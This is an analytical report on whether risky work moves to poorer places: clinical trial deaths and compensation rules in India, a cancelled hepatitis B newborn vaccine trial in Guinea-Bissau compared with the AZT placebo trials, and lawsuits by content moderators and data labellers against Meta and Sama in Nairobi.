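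But people who join trials are often very ill. In a statement to parliament, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2012) pointed out that participants may die of cancer, another terminal illness or something unrelated, as well as from side effects. Suppose that 1,000 people with advanced cancer join a trial and half of them get the new drug. If 150 people die in each half, the 300 deaths are no sign that the drug raised the death rate. If 170 die in the half that got the drug and 150 in the other, the drug may have caused about 20 deaths, but nobody could tell which ones.

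Officials instead judged the deaths one at a time. The table uses figures from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's 2012 statement and its *Serious Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (2013). The number of global trials that the regulator approved each year comes from Saravanan's *An ethnomethodological approach to examine exploitation*. Each year's deaths include those of people in trials that began earlier.

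| Year | Global trials approved | Deaths during trials | Deaths attributed to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 391 | 637 | not given |
| 2010 | 500 | 668 | 22 |
| 2011 | 325 | 438 | 16 |
| 2012 | 262 | 436 | 16 |

Officials attributed 89 of the 2,868 deaths from 2005 to 2012 to trials, according to Business Standard's *Only 45 of 2,868 clinical trial deaths compensated since 2005*. By that count, the 82 payments would cover 92% of the cases in which sponsors owed compensation.

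The figure of 89 may be too low. The experts who decide the cause of a death may draw on reports from the investigator, the sponsor and the ethics committee. The sponsor has to pay if the drug caused the death, and the investigator often works for the sponsor. But even if officials missed half of the deaths that drugs caused, the true number would be about 180, or 6% of the total.

The timing of the payments is more damning. By March 2013 sponsors had paid in only 45 of the 89 cases, and in two of the 16 from 2012. In those two cases, Novartis had given one family 250,000 rupees and Sun, an Indian company, had made an interim payment of 50,000 rupees. The number of paid cases reached 82 only after the Supreme Court took an interest, so many families apparently got money because someone else had gone to court.

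### What the 2013 rules required

An ethics committee reviews each trial before it starts and is supposed to protect the participants. Activists accused private committees of approving whatever companies paid them to review, and a sponsor refused by one committee could try another. From February 2013, every committee had to register with the national regulator, which set rules on membership and conflicts of interest. Sponsors also had to report every committee they had applied to. More than 800 committee members received training, according to Roy Chaudhury and Mehta.

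The court's order on consent required investigators to film themselves explaining the trial to each participant, in addition to collecting a signature. A film can show whether a doctor mentioned the risks and whether the patient seemed to understand, but not whether the patient had anywhere else to go for treatment.

Filming can also hinder trials. Sivanandan and colleagues were testing a treatment for premature babies who could not breathe properly, and there was no time to set up a camera while a baby needed help. They asked the ethics committees to waive the filming requirement. One committee refused, so its hospital could not take part. In 2015 the government limited the requirement to vulnerable participants in trials of new substances, and allowed sound recordings alone in trials of HIV and leprosy drugs.

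The third reform set the price of a death. If experts attribute a death to the trial, the sponsor owes

compensation = B × F × R / 99.37

where B is 800,000 rupees, F depends on age and R on how ill the person already was. F falls from 228.54 for children to 99.37 for people over 65. R is 4 for a healthy volunteer and 0.5 for a patient whom doctors do not expect to live another six months. The death of a healthy child therefore costs the sponsor about 7.4 million rupees and that of a terminally ill child about 920,000. For a healthy person over 65 the figure is 3.2 million. If a patient was at least 90% likely to die within 30 days anyway, the sponsor pays a flat 200,000.

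Unlike the calculation based on Hamilton's work, this formula requires payment for the harm itself, even if the family never complains. It does not include the participant's income, so a labourer's death costs as much as an engineer's. However, officials chose B so that the interest on it would equal the minimum wage of an unskilled worker in Delhi, which means a death in India still costs less because Indian wages are low. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare also reported three deaths for which nobody received compensation because officials could not locate an heir.

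Without such a rule, injured people usually have to sue and prove that someone was at fault, as Nigerian families tried to do after Pfizer tested its antibiotic Trovan on their children in 1996. Participants injured through no fault of the researchers get nothing from a lawsuit. Chingarande and Moodley compared five large emerging economies and found the most comprehensive rules in India and no specific law in China. The United States had no national policy on compensation. An American sponsor that went to India after 2013 therefore faced stricter compensation rules than it did at home, which is the opposite of ethics dumping.

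The first compensation rules went further than most sponsors would accept. They required sponsors to pay even when a drug failed to work or when a participant given a placebo got no benefit from it. The government later limited both requirements to cases in which participants had not received the standard care set out in the trial plan. From December 2014, sponsors could also stop paying for a participant's medical care once it was clear that the trial had not caused the injury.

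The court also wanted sponsors to show that a new drug's benefits justified its risks, that it improved on existing treatments and that it served an unmet medical need in India. These criteria address the complaint that Indians were testing drugs for other people's diseases, but their effect depends on whether officials are willing to turn sponsors away.

### Where the trials went

Approvals of global trials peaked in 2010 and had fallen by almost half by 2012, before the court's orders and the new rules. The number of Indian trials of all kinds on ClinicalTrials.gov fell less sharply, growing by 21.4% a year from 2005 to 2010 and then shrinking by 10.1% a year until 2012, according to *PARTAKE Survey of Public Knowledge and Perceptions of Clinical Research in India*.

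This early decline is the most useful evidence on whether trials follow the path of least resistance. Sponsors did not yet have to pay the new compensation or film participants giving consent, so the cost of a trial had changed little. Protest and press coverage had increased sharply, and Sariola and colleagues consider them the main cause of the fall. But they also mention the recession, and the regulator had become slow and unpredictable, which would deter even sponsors unaware of the protests.

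Approvals dropped much further after the 2013 rules. Sariola and colleagues put them at a fifth of the 2010 peak in one passage and at half the 2011 and 2012 level in another, which would be about a third of the peak. The American research contractor Quintiles and the drug company AstraZeneca closed units in Hyderabad and Bengaluru. By then both costs and resistance had risen, so we cannot tell from this second fall which mattered more.

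It is less clear that the trials moved to other countries. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta say that Indian and foreign companies turned to alternative sites, and Sivanandan and colleagues say that many foreign-funded trials left, but neither follows particular trials to a new host population. *Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, attributes the drop mainly to sponsors waiting for the regulator to clarify the rules, which would mean that many trials were delayed rather than moved.

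Moving a trial is also hard because it requires another country that will approve it reasonably quickly. *The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)* describes a trial of a combination pill against heart disease that was recruiting at 22 Indian sites when the rules changed. Its organisers had approval in ten countries, but getting it took about a year in Indonesia and Tanzania. In Brazil, China and Argentina, they gave up after two years of trying.

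The reforms harmed some research that India needed. Sivanandan and colleagues tested a substance from goat lungs, developed in India to help premature babies breathe. They applied for approval in November 2013 and received the last one they needed 30 months later. Each hospital's ethics committee had to agree. Because the British foundation Wellcome was funding the trial, a government panel on foreign funding also had to review it, but the panel met only once every three months and would not look at the application until all the other reviewers had finished. Private hospitals did not take part because sponsors had to provide free care for injuries until the cause was established, and nearly every very sick baby has complications. A large drug company can absorb such costs more easily than a public hospital can.

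### The 2019 rules

Even the possibility that sponsors would leave affected what the government was willing to require. Campaigners wanted sponsors to keep supplying a successful drug to participants after the trial. The government did not make this an obligation in the 2013 legislation, and Sariola and colleagues cite evidence that it feared making India too expensive. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2018) told parliament that when the government published new draft rules in 2018, the World Health Organization warned by email that sponsors might go elsewhere.

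The final New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019 kept the registration of ethics committees, the compensation formula and the narrower version of recorded consent. For the first time, they also covered medical research that does not involve new drugs, as Paramasivan, Davies and colleagues (2021) note in *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*. But they were more lenient in other respects. A hospital without its own ethics committee may now use one in the same city or within 50 km, according to *An analysis of deficiencies in the ethics committee data*. Much of the loosening had happened earlier, when the regulator dropped a limit of three simultaneous trials per investigator and a minimum number of beds for each hospital.

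The number of trials has since recovered, though India has not returned to its 2005 rules. *Phase III Trials in India* examined 1,385 trials from before and after the reforms of the mid-2010s, 979 of them from the later period. The share that randomly assigned patients to treatments, which makes the results more reliable, rose from 89% to 95%.

The rules still need someone to enforce them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court heard allegations that 58 companies had tested drugs on about 500 patients at a public hospital in Ahmedabad since 2021 without the required ethics committee, as Counterview (2025) reported. The allegations came from Swasthya Adhikar Manch, whose 2012 petition was still before the court in April 2026. By then its lawyer was citing almost 8,000 deaths during trials, according to ThePrint's *SC seeks composite documents on clinical trial rules and shortcomings in those* (2026).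 The government considers the case moot because of the 2019 rules and later amendments. If the allegations are true, poor patients in India still depend on the same small group of campaigners to notice when a hospital ignores the law.

### Who got the drugs

If sponsors choose countries because of local need, people there should be able to buy the drug afterwards. Miller, Mello and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries*, checked this for 34 new drugs, all from large companies and approved by American regulators in 2012 or 2014. They identified where 563 trials took place and searched the website of each country's regulator. Within five years of American approval, only five of the drugs (15%) were approved in every country that had tested them.

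That standard is demanding because the typical drug had been tested in 25 countries besides the United States, and a single missing approval was enough for it to fail. At the country level, 18 of the 39 high-income countries had access to all the drugs they had helped to test, compared with two of the 22 upper-middle-income countries and two of the nine lower-middle-income ones. The share was higher among lower-middle-income countries than upper-middle-income ones, probably because each had tested fewer drugs. Access was lowest in Africa.

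The same study gives little support to the idea that drug companies test on poor people in order to sell to rich ones. All 34 drugs were tested in at least one high-income country besides the United States, and Germany hosted trials of 31 of them. Only one, a drug for drug-resistant tuberculosis, was tested in a low-income country. Poorer countries were less likely to host trials, but those that did were also less likely than richer countries to get all the drugs they had tested.

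Sariola and colleagues cite a study of 224 trials with Indian sites, 91 of which led to a drug that regulators approved in India, the European Union or the United States. In 36 of those 91 cases, the drug was not approved in India, even though the Indian regulator requires sponsors to promise to sell it there.

Approval does not make a drug affordable either. Homedes and Ugalde (2015), in *Availability and affordability of new medicines in Latin American countries*, followed 33 drugs that companies had tested in the region. They found prices for 18 of them, and a course or a year of treatment cost more than a month's minimum wage in all but one case. Lack of access was not always a loss, because independent drug bulletins judged 20 of the 25 medicines they assessed to be no better than existing treatments and to have significant side effects.

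### Patients whom trials pass over

For people with rare diseases, the problem is often a lack of trials. Chakraborty, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Rare disease patients in India are rarely involved in international orphan drug trials*, looked at 63 rare-disease drugs that American regulators approved between 2009 and 2020. Of the 202 trials they could trace, nine had recruited patients in India, which has an estimated 70 to 96 million people with such diseases. Only 11 of the others had recruited in any low-income or lower-middle-income country.

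Being left out of trials harms patients in two ways. Most rare diseases are genetic, and a drug may work differently in populations that researchers never studied. A trial may also be a patient's only chance of treatment. For one seven-year-old with Morquio syndrome, an inherited disease, a year's supply of the right drug would have cost 25 million rupees, 77 times what the child's father earned in a year. Chakraborty and colleagues had found in earlier work that Indian patients were desperate to join foreign trials and wanted the government to make it easier.

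The 2013 reforms may have kept some of these trials away, but the study cannot show this because it does not compare the years before and after them. Chakraborty and colleagues list regulatory obstacles among the possible reasons, along with the cost of importing experimental drugs and poor contact between Indian doctors and foreign sponsors. The most basic of these is that Indian doctors have identified patients with only about 450 of the 6,000 to 8,000 known rare diseases. Even if salaries are low and the regulator is weak, a sponsor cannot recruit people whose illness nobody has diagnosed. The 2019 rules waive the fee for trials of rare-disease drugs and can let a company sell such a drug in India without testing it there if certain other countries have already approved it.

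## The cancelled newborn vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

India's government had invited foreign trials and protected participants only after campaigners went to court. In Guinea-Bissau, a small and very poor West African country, the government itself blocked a foreign trial in 2026. The researchers had planned to vaccinate half of about 14,000 newborns against hepatitis B at birth and make the other half wait six weeks.

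Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver, and a mother can pass it to her baby during birth. About 90% of babies infected this way become chronic carriers, at high risk of cirrhosis and liver cancer, according to the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. A birth dose of the vaccine, given within a day of birth, prevents 70–95% of these infections. Babies in Guinea-Bissau get their first hepatitis B vaccine at six weeks, too late to prevent infection at birth.

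### What the researchers planned

The Bandim Health Project, a collaboration between the University of Southern Denmark and Guinea-Bissau's health ministry, has studied children in the country since 1978. Its leaders believe that vaccines have *non-specific effects*, meaning they change how well the body copes with other diseases, for better or worse. Three of the group's earlier trials found that giving low-birth-weight newborns a tuberculosis vaccine soon after birth cut their deaths by 38%, according to the project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026). Nobody had tested in a randomised trial whether the hepatitis B birth dose has such effects. Two observational studies from West Africa had suggested that later doses of the vaccine might harm children's general health, especially girls'.

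The researchers wanted to enrol at least 14,500 newborns over two years, starting at the national hospital in the capital, Bissau. Every baby would get the usual tuberculosis and polio vaccines at birth and hepatitis B vaccines at 6, 10 and 14 weeks. A random half would also get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth. According to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026), the main outcome was death or a first hospital admission for infection within 42 days. The researchers would also check for eczema by age two and for problems with brain development by age five.

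Two private foundations supported the trial. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also gave the Danish university $1.6 million for it, without a competition, as Devex reported in *Guinea-Bissau still debating controversial US hepatitis B vaccine trial*.

The researchers had a reasonable argument for the timing. Guinea-Bissau had decided to introduce the birth dose for all newborns, but not until 2027 or 2028. The Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B vaccine at birth* called the time until then a "unique window of opportunity" to compare the current policy with the future one. If the birth dose had harmful side effects, other governments would want to know, since only 15 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region give it. No baby would get fewer vaccines than the country already provided.

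### Two baselines

WHO replied that the birth dose has a proven benefit and that withholding it exposes babies to serious and perhaps irreversible harm. WHO estimates that more than 12% of adults in Guinea-Bissau have chronic hepatitis B. *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*, from the University of Minnesota's news service CIDRAP, puts the figure at nearly one in five.

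A rough calculation shows why the two sides could see the trial so differently. Suppose that 12% of the mothers carry the virus and that, without a birth dose, one carrier in ten passes it to her baby. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true rate depends on how much virus the mothers have in their blood. Suppose also that the birth dose prevents 72% of these infections, the average in a review that the protocol cites.

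| What happens to the 14,500 babies | Infected at birth |
|---|---|
| No trial, and no birth dose for anyone | 174 |
| The trial, with a birth dose for half | 111 |
| A birth dose for everyone | 49 |

The trial would lead to about 60 fewer infected babies than no trial, but about 60 more than vaccinating everyone. Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) compares the trial with no trial when it says that the trial would reduce the number of infants exposed to infection, while WHO compared it with vaccinating everyone.

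This is a dispute about the *standard of care*, the treatment that people in a trial's comparison group are entitled to receive. One view is that it should be the best proven treatment anywhere in the world. The other is that it should be whatever they would have received locally, so researchers must not leave them worse off but need not make them better off.

The local view is most persuasive when the researchers can't provide the better treatment either. These researchers could have provided it. The birth dose was scarce in Guinea-Bissau's health service, but the trial was going to have vaccination teams working every day of the year and enough vaccine for half the babies. WHO objected that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical."

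### The AZT trials

Doctors had the same argument in the 1990s about HIV. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT reduced transmission from mother to child from about 25% to about 8%. Women took it for weeks or months during pregnancy and by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drugs cost about $800 per mother, far beyond the health budgets of the countries with the most infected women. Researchers therefore designed shorter, cheaper courses and tested them in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, mostly against a placebo.

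Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They counted 16 in developing countries, and in 15 of them some or all of the women received no drug against HIV. The American government was paying for nine of the 15. In both trials then under way in the United States, all the women could get such drugs.

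Lurie and Wolfe had two main arguments. The first was that, since AZT was known to work, researchers should have asked whether a short course was about as good as the long one, a scientific question they could have answered without a placebo. The second concerned the local standard of care. Women in Uganda or Côte d'Ivoire went without AZT because it was too expensive, not because their doctors doubted that it worked, so a researcher who takes that as the standard is treating a lack of money as a reason to give people less.

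Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the National Institutes of Health and the CDC, answered in the same journal. They argued that a health ministry in a poor country needs to know whether a short course is better than no treatment, because its patients get none. If 15% of babies became infected after a short course and 8% after a long one, the short course would clearly be worse, but without a placebo group the ministry could not be sure how much it helped, because infection rates vary with breastfeeding and the mothers' health. Varmus and Satcher also quoted a Ugandan research official, Edward Mbidde, who objected to Americans deciding what Ugandans might study in their own country.

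Trial results from Thailand gave each side some evidence. In February 1998 a placebo trial there showed that a short course of AZT cut transmission by half, from about 19% to 9%, and sponsors then stopped giving placebos in the other trials. The placebo trial had produced a useful answer quickly. But another team in Thailand showed that a trial without a placebo was feasible too. It had been giving AZT to every woman and comparing shorter courses with a long one, and it found that the shortest course was clearly inferior and that some of the intermediate ones worked about as well as the long one.

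The Bandim researchers reject the comparison with these trials. Their *Hepatitis B Birth claim corrections table* (2026) says that, "unlike those trials", their trial gives no child less than the national standard. That is a weak distinction, because most women given a placebo in the AZT trials also got what their countries normally provided, which was no AZT.

The Guinea-Bissau trial was harder to justify than the AZT trials, so someone could accept those and still reject it. The AZT researchers were looking for a treatment that poor countries could afford, and the placebo groups helped them find it. Guinea-Bissau had already chosen the birth dose. Its babies would have risked liver disease to answer a question about other illnesses, and the main results would have covered only the first six weeks of life, decades before most liver cancers appear.

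### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

The World Medical Association, which represents doctors' organisations, sets out the best-known ethical rules for medical research in its Declaration of Helsinki. In 2000, after the AZT dispute, it revised the declaration to say that researchers should test new treatments against the best current ones. In 2002 it added a note allowing placebos if there were compelling scientific reasons to use them, or if the condition was minor and patients would face no added risk of serious harm.

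The current text, from 2024, is stricter than that note. Where a proven treatment exists, researchers may withhold it only if they both have compelling scientific reasons and expose participants to no "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" by doing so. The declaration measures that added risk against the best proven treatment, so researchers cannot justify withholding it by pointing to the local standard of care.

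The original Guinea-Bissau design fails the second condition, since a chronic infection that begins at birth is serious and usually permanent. It is also doubtful under the first, because WHO saw no credible sign of a safety problem that could justify the risk and thought the results would be unreliable without a placebo for the control group. The researchers' record also matters. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026) reports that the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen found they had not publicised a trial that showed no effect from another vaccine.

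The researchers could have run a much safer trial by testing all the mothers for the virus, vaccinating every baby of a carrier, and assigning only the remaining babies at random. Most European countries give the birth dose only to babies whose mothers carry the virus, because other babies have little to gain from it. The researchers could also have studied eczema and brain development in Denmark, where routine vaccination starts at three months, by offering an extra dose to babies of uninfected mothers. Deaths and severe infections are probably too rare among Danish newborns for a trial of this size, so the researchers did have a scientific reason to study the main outcome in a poorer country.

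The researchers had considered testing mothers but decided against it because they worried about telling women that they carried the virus when the health system could not guarantee them treatment. That is a real problem, but not testing the women also leaves their babies unprotected. The August revision of Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) added both testing and a placebo.

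### From pause to police raid

Danish ethics committees do not review studies that take place entirely abroad. The original plan therefore needed only the approval of Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee, which it received on 5 November 2025. Later that month, army officers seized power in the country.

The public learned about the trial from US sources. The CDC had to announce its award in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and CIDRAP reported it in December, according to its later article *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical*. Scientists in many countries condemned the trial's design.

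In January 2026 Guinea-Bissau's government suspended the trial for a review and asked for help from Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. The country's director-general of public health, Armando Sifna, said that officials had too little evidence from the ethics committee and had not yet met to make a national decision. The researchers had been treating the committee's approval as sufficient. Health Policy Watch's *Confusion over cancellation of controversial hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau* reports that it was unclear at the time whether the trial was over.

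WHO published its objections on 13 February. Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister, João Bernardo Vieira, then told Reuters that the trial was "not going to happen, period", citing criticism from researchers and members of the US Congress. In March the University of Southern Denmark also put the study on hold.

The researchers rewrote their protocol, and on 14 July the national ethics committee approved it again. The university's committee gave a favourable opinion on 30 September, and the dean of health sciences approved the study on 7 October. He told CIDRAP that the study still could not begin without authorisation from Guinea-Bissau's government (*Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university*). Rolling Stone first reported the approval and, citing unnamed sources, said that CDC leaders were pushing for the study to resume.

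The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Denies US$1.6m Vaccine Trial* (2026) reports that six days later the health minister, Quinhin Nantote, denied having authorised anything, while the researchers said they were still waiting for clearance. Nantote was angry that "neither I, as minister, nor those responsible, had been informed", according to Fisher (2026), in *Guinea-Bissau Ends HBV Vaccine Trial After October 19 Raid*. On 19 October the police searched the Bandim Health Project's offices and seized hepatitis B vaccines. They said this was part of an investigation and did not mean anything was wrong with the vaccines. Within days the lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, announced that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval.

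### How a poor state could refuse

Guinea-Bissau's government had a power that the residents of Warren County lacked. The trial could not legally start without its permission, so officials could stop it without a lawsuit or a protest. The government also had little to lose by refusing. Its main risk was annoying Washington, since the American grant was small, at $1.6 million over five years, and was going to a Danish university. India's government had more to lose because it depended on a large trials industry.

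But the government had this power all along, and it probably would not have used it without the publicity. It suspended the trial only after the outcry in December, and the minister's denial in October came within a week of the Rolling Stone report. Vieira gave foreign criticism as the reason for stopping. The critics also had political reasons to pay attention, because a panel appointed by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had just voted to stop recommending the birth dose for all American newborns, as The Express Tribune's *WHO flags issues with US vaccine trial* (2026) notes. A similar trial with an obscure private sponsor might have attracted no attention.

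The national ethics committee, which was supposed to protect the babies, approved the trial twice, including the version without testing of mothers. There is little sign that parents had any say in the outcome. The people who refused on their behalf served a military government, and the minister's recorded complaint was largely that others had bypassed him. Their refusal protected the babies from a badly designed trial this time, but a minister might have approved it if the researchers had courted him more carefully.

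The researchers had worked in Guinea-Bissau for almost five decades and needed a place where newborns did not yet get the vaccine, so it is hard to argue that they picked the country because it looked unable to resist. Its political weakness may have mattered more to the trial's design than to the choice of country, since a Danish trial that left the babies of infected mothers unprotected would have needed approval from a Danish ethics committee. In that respect the original plan resembles ethics dumping, even though the researchers seem to have believed they were helping.

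The trial does not appear to have moved to another country so far, although 31 others in WHO's African region do not give the birth dose either. The group's staff, hospital contacts and decades of records are all in Bissau. Newborns in Guinea-Bissau still do not routinely get the vaccine, including the half who would have received it in the trial. WHO has offered to help the government introduce it sooner than 2028.

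## Data labelling and content moderation in Nairobi

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi sued Meta, Facebook's American owner, and Kenyan judges let the cases go ahead. Kenya's president sided with the outsourcing firm that had employed the moderators. In Kenya the resistance came from the people affected, whereas in Guinea-Bissau the government refused a foreign project and the families it would have affected had little say.

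### From client to worker

An *outsourcing firm* employs workers to do tasks for another company, its client. The firm in most of the Kenyan disputes is Sama, which had its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. Clients such as Meta and OpenAI decided what needed doing, wrote the rules and often supplied the software. Sama hired the workers, paid them, set their shifts and dismissed them. The workers had contracts only with Sama, although a change in a client's rules could alter their whole working day.

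*Content moderation* means reviewing posts, images and videos to decide whether a platform should remove them. Videos that users report go into a queue, and a moderator watches as much of each one as necessary, removes it if it breaks the platform's rules, and moves on to the next. Data labelling can involve equally unpleasant material. To stop ChatGPT from producing descriptions of child abuse, OpenAI needed a program that could recognise them, and such a program is trained on thousands of passages that people have read and labelled.

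About three dozen Sama workers read those passages for OpenAI from November 2021. Perrigo reported that the texts described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in detail. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the rest had to cover its offices, benefits and managers. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was about 70.

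The legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.50 an hour, so Sama was paying roughly the going rate for junior office work. Kenya's low wages are enough to explain why text labelling went there, but not why the workers had so little protection from what they read. Better protection would have cost a client like OpenAI very little.

Sama presented its jobs as a way out of poverty. According to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Sama claimed that its workers' incomes quadrupled after four years and that it wanted them to move on to other employers within two. Vota questions whether either happened. Young people's incomes tend to rise anyway, so the income claim would be much more convincing if Sama had compared its workers with similar people it did not hire. Still, many applicants clearly preferred the job to their alternatives.

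### Facebook's moderators

In February 2019 Facebook announced its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, which Sama would run in Nairobi (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya*). The centre needed people who understood Amharic, Somali, Zulu and other languages, so Sama recruited across the continent. One recruit had taught science at a university in Ethiopia. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) calls him Wabe to protect him. Within a few weeks of starting work, he recognised friends in the material he was reviewing.

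In early 2022 Kenyan moderators took home about $1.50 an hour, and foreign moderators, who received a relocation bonus, took home about $2.20. A foreign moderator who lost the job could also lose the right to stay in Kenya. Kenya has a labour court and active unions, but migrants whose work permits are tied to a contractor are badly placed to use them. This is a different kind of weakness from that of a poor neighbourhood in Michigan.

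In December 2024 lawyers gave the court the results of psychiatric examinations of 144 former moderators. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder, and about four-fifths of the cases were severe. Many also had depression or anxiety. Most had left the job at least a year earlier.

All 144 were suing Meta and had volunteered for the examination, so they may have been in worse health than other moderators. But even if none of the other 41 claimants in the lawsuit had PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 78%. It is harder to say how much of this the job caused, because nobody had examined them before they started and some came from countries at war. Ethiopian moderators may have lost relatives in the conflict shown in the videos they were reviewing.

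### Moderators in the United States

Facebook's American moderators also worked for outsourcing firms. At Cognizant's site in Phoenix they earned about $15 an hour in 2019, and Facebook then promised at least $18. That is roughly ten times what Kenyans took home, though living in Phoenix costs far more. The Americans watched the same kinds of videos, and some developed PTSD too.

The two groups differed more in what they could do about it. Selena Scola, a moderator in California, sued Facebook in September 2018. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to 11,250 current and former moderators in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim money for treatment and up to $50,000 in damages. Facebook also agreed to have its American contractors offer weekly sessions with a licensed counsellor,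 and to let moderators mute videos or watch them in black and white.

The settlement averaged about $4,600 a person before legal fees, which is not much for a lasting illness. But the moderators got it 20 months after Scola sued, and Facebook could hardly dispute the jurisdiction of a court a few miles from its headquarters. The settlement did not cover Nairobi, where moderators had already been working for a year.

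Resistance in the United States also caused work to move. Cognizant decided in 2019 to stop moderating for Facebook after journalists described conditions at its sites, and Facebook said it would expand another contractor's site in Texas. Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* says that Sama followed Cognizant in leaving content moderation and that nobody had a good answer to the workers' suffering. When Cognizant left, though, the work went to other American workers, whom the settlement would soon cover.

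### Motaung's lawsuit

Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, was one of the first people Sama hired as a Facebook moderator. In the summer of 2019 he and more than 100 colleagues threatened to strike for better pay and conditions. Sama dismissed him, saying he had bullied and coerced others, and the strike collapsed.

In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi. He said that the companies had not told recruits what they would be watching and had neglected their mental health. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he also claimed that the companies had brought in people from poorer parts of Africa who then had no choice but to stay. His lawyers called this human trafficking and his dismissal union-busting.

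Meta asked the court to remove it from the case, arguing that Kenyan law did not apply to it because it was not registered in Kenya. If Meta had been right, Motaung could have sued only Sama in Kenya, even for decisions that Meta had made. In February 2023 a judge refused Meta's request.

### The mass dismissal and the Arendse case

Sama had by then announced that it was giving up content moderation. It blamed the economic climate and said it would concentrate on labelling data. Meta said it respected Sama's decision. Cori Crider, a director of Foxglove, the British legal group supporting Motaung, told TIME that Meta had ended the contract "just as Facebook moderators were organizing for better conditions".

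More than 180 moderators lost their jobs. In March 2023, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm that Meta had chosen to take over the work. They said that the dismissals were unlawful and that Majorel was refusing to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. The number of claimants in the case, known as *Arendse*, later grew to 185.

The court temporarily blocked the dismissals and the transfer of the work to Majorel. In June 2023 a judge provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and Sama as its agent, because the moderators did Meta's work on Meta's systems and under Meta's rules. He ordered the companies to provide proper psychiatric care. Meta appealed, and settlement talks failed in October.

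Meta again argued that it was a foreign company "not carrying on business in Kenya", according to *Kenya* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument and confirmed that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

The ruling settled only which court could hear the claims, not whether Meta had treated anyone unlawfully or owed them money. Motaung had waited two years and four months for an answer to this preliminary question, longer than the American moderators waited for their settlement.

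The cases are still open. The claimants want more than $1.6 billion, according to Hapa Kenya (2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who did not comply. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that supports the workers, was still calling for compensation and for an investigation of the companies, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

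The review centre also exposed Meta to a lawsuit unrelated to working conditions, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal institute accuse the company of spreading hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is Abrham Meareg, whose father, a chemistry professor, was killed by gunmen in 2021 after Facebook posts had called for action against him. Meta said that its terms of service required users to sue in the United States. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court took the case anyway because moderators were reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the men sued. By that reasoning, a company that sends moderation work to a country may have to answer in that country's courts for much more than how it treats moderators. This gives companies another reason to prefer a country where nobody is likely to sue.

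### The bill

Two months after the appeal ruling, Kenya's government proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. It would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any employment claim its workers bring, even if another company benefited from their work. SOMO concludes that the bill would stop workers from suing Meta, though they could still sue Sama.

In December 2024, President William Ruto noticed a Sama representative at a public meeting in Nairobi. He said the company had faced "real trouble" in court and had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. "Now I can report to you that we have changed the law," he added, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. But Parliament was still considering the bill.

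Ruto's account is the most direct evidence in the Kenyan case that a company considered resistance when choosing a location. If it is accurate, lawsuits made Sama ready to leave even though Kenyan wages had not changed. But Sama, which stayed in Nairobi, wanted a new law and so had reason to exaggerate its readiness to leave. Ruto also had reason to exaggerate how many jobs he had saved.

Meta denies asking for the bill. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader who drafted it, said the idea came from the outsourcing industry, which employed thousands of people and might one day employ millions. At an event with Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, Ruto had thanked Meta for considering Kenya and promised new outsourcing legislation. SOMO dates the event to March 2024, six months before the appeal ruling. The government therefore wanted to attract outsourcing before Meta lost, although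 the ruling may have made it more eager to protect clients.

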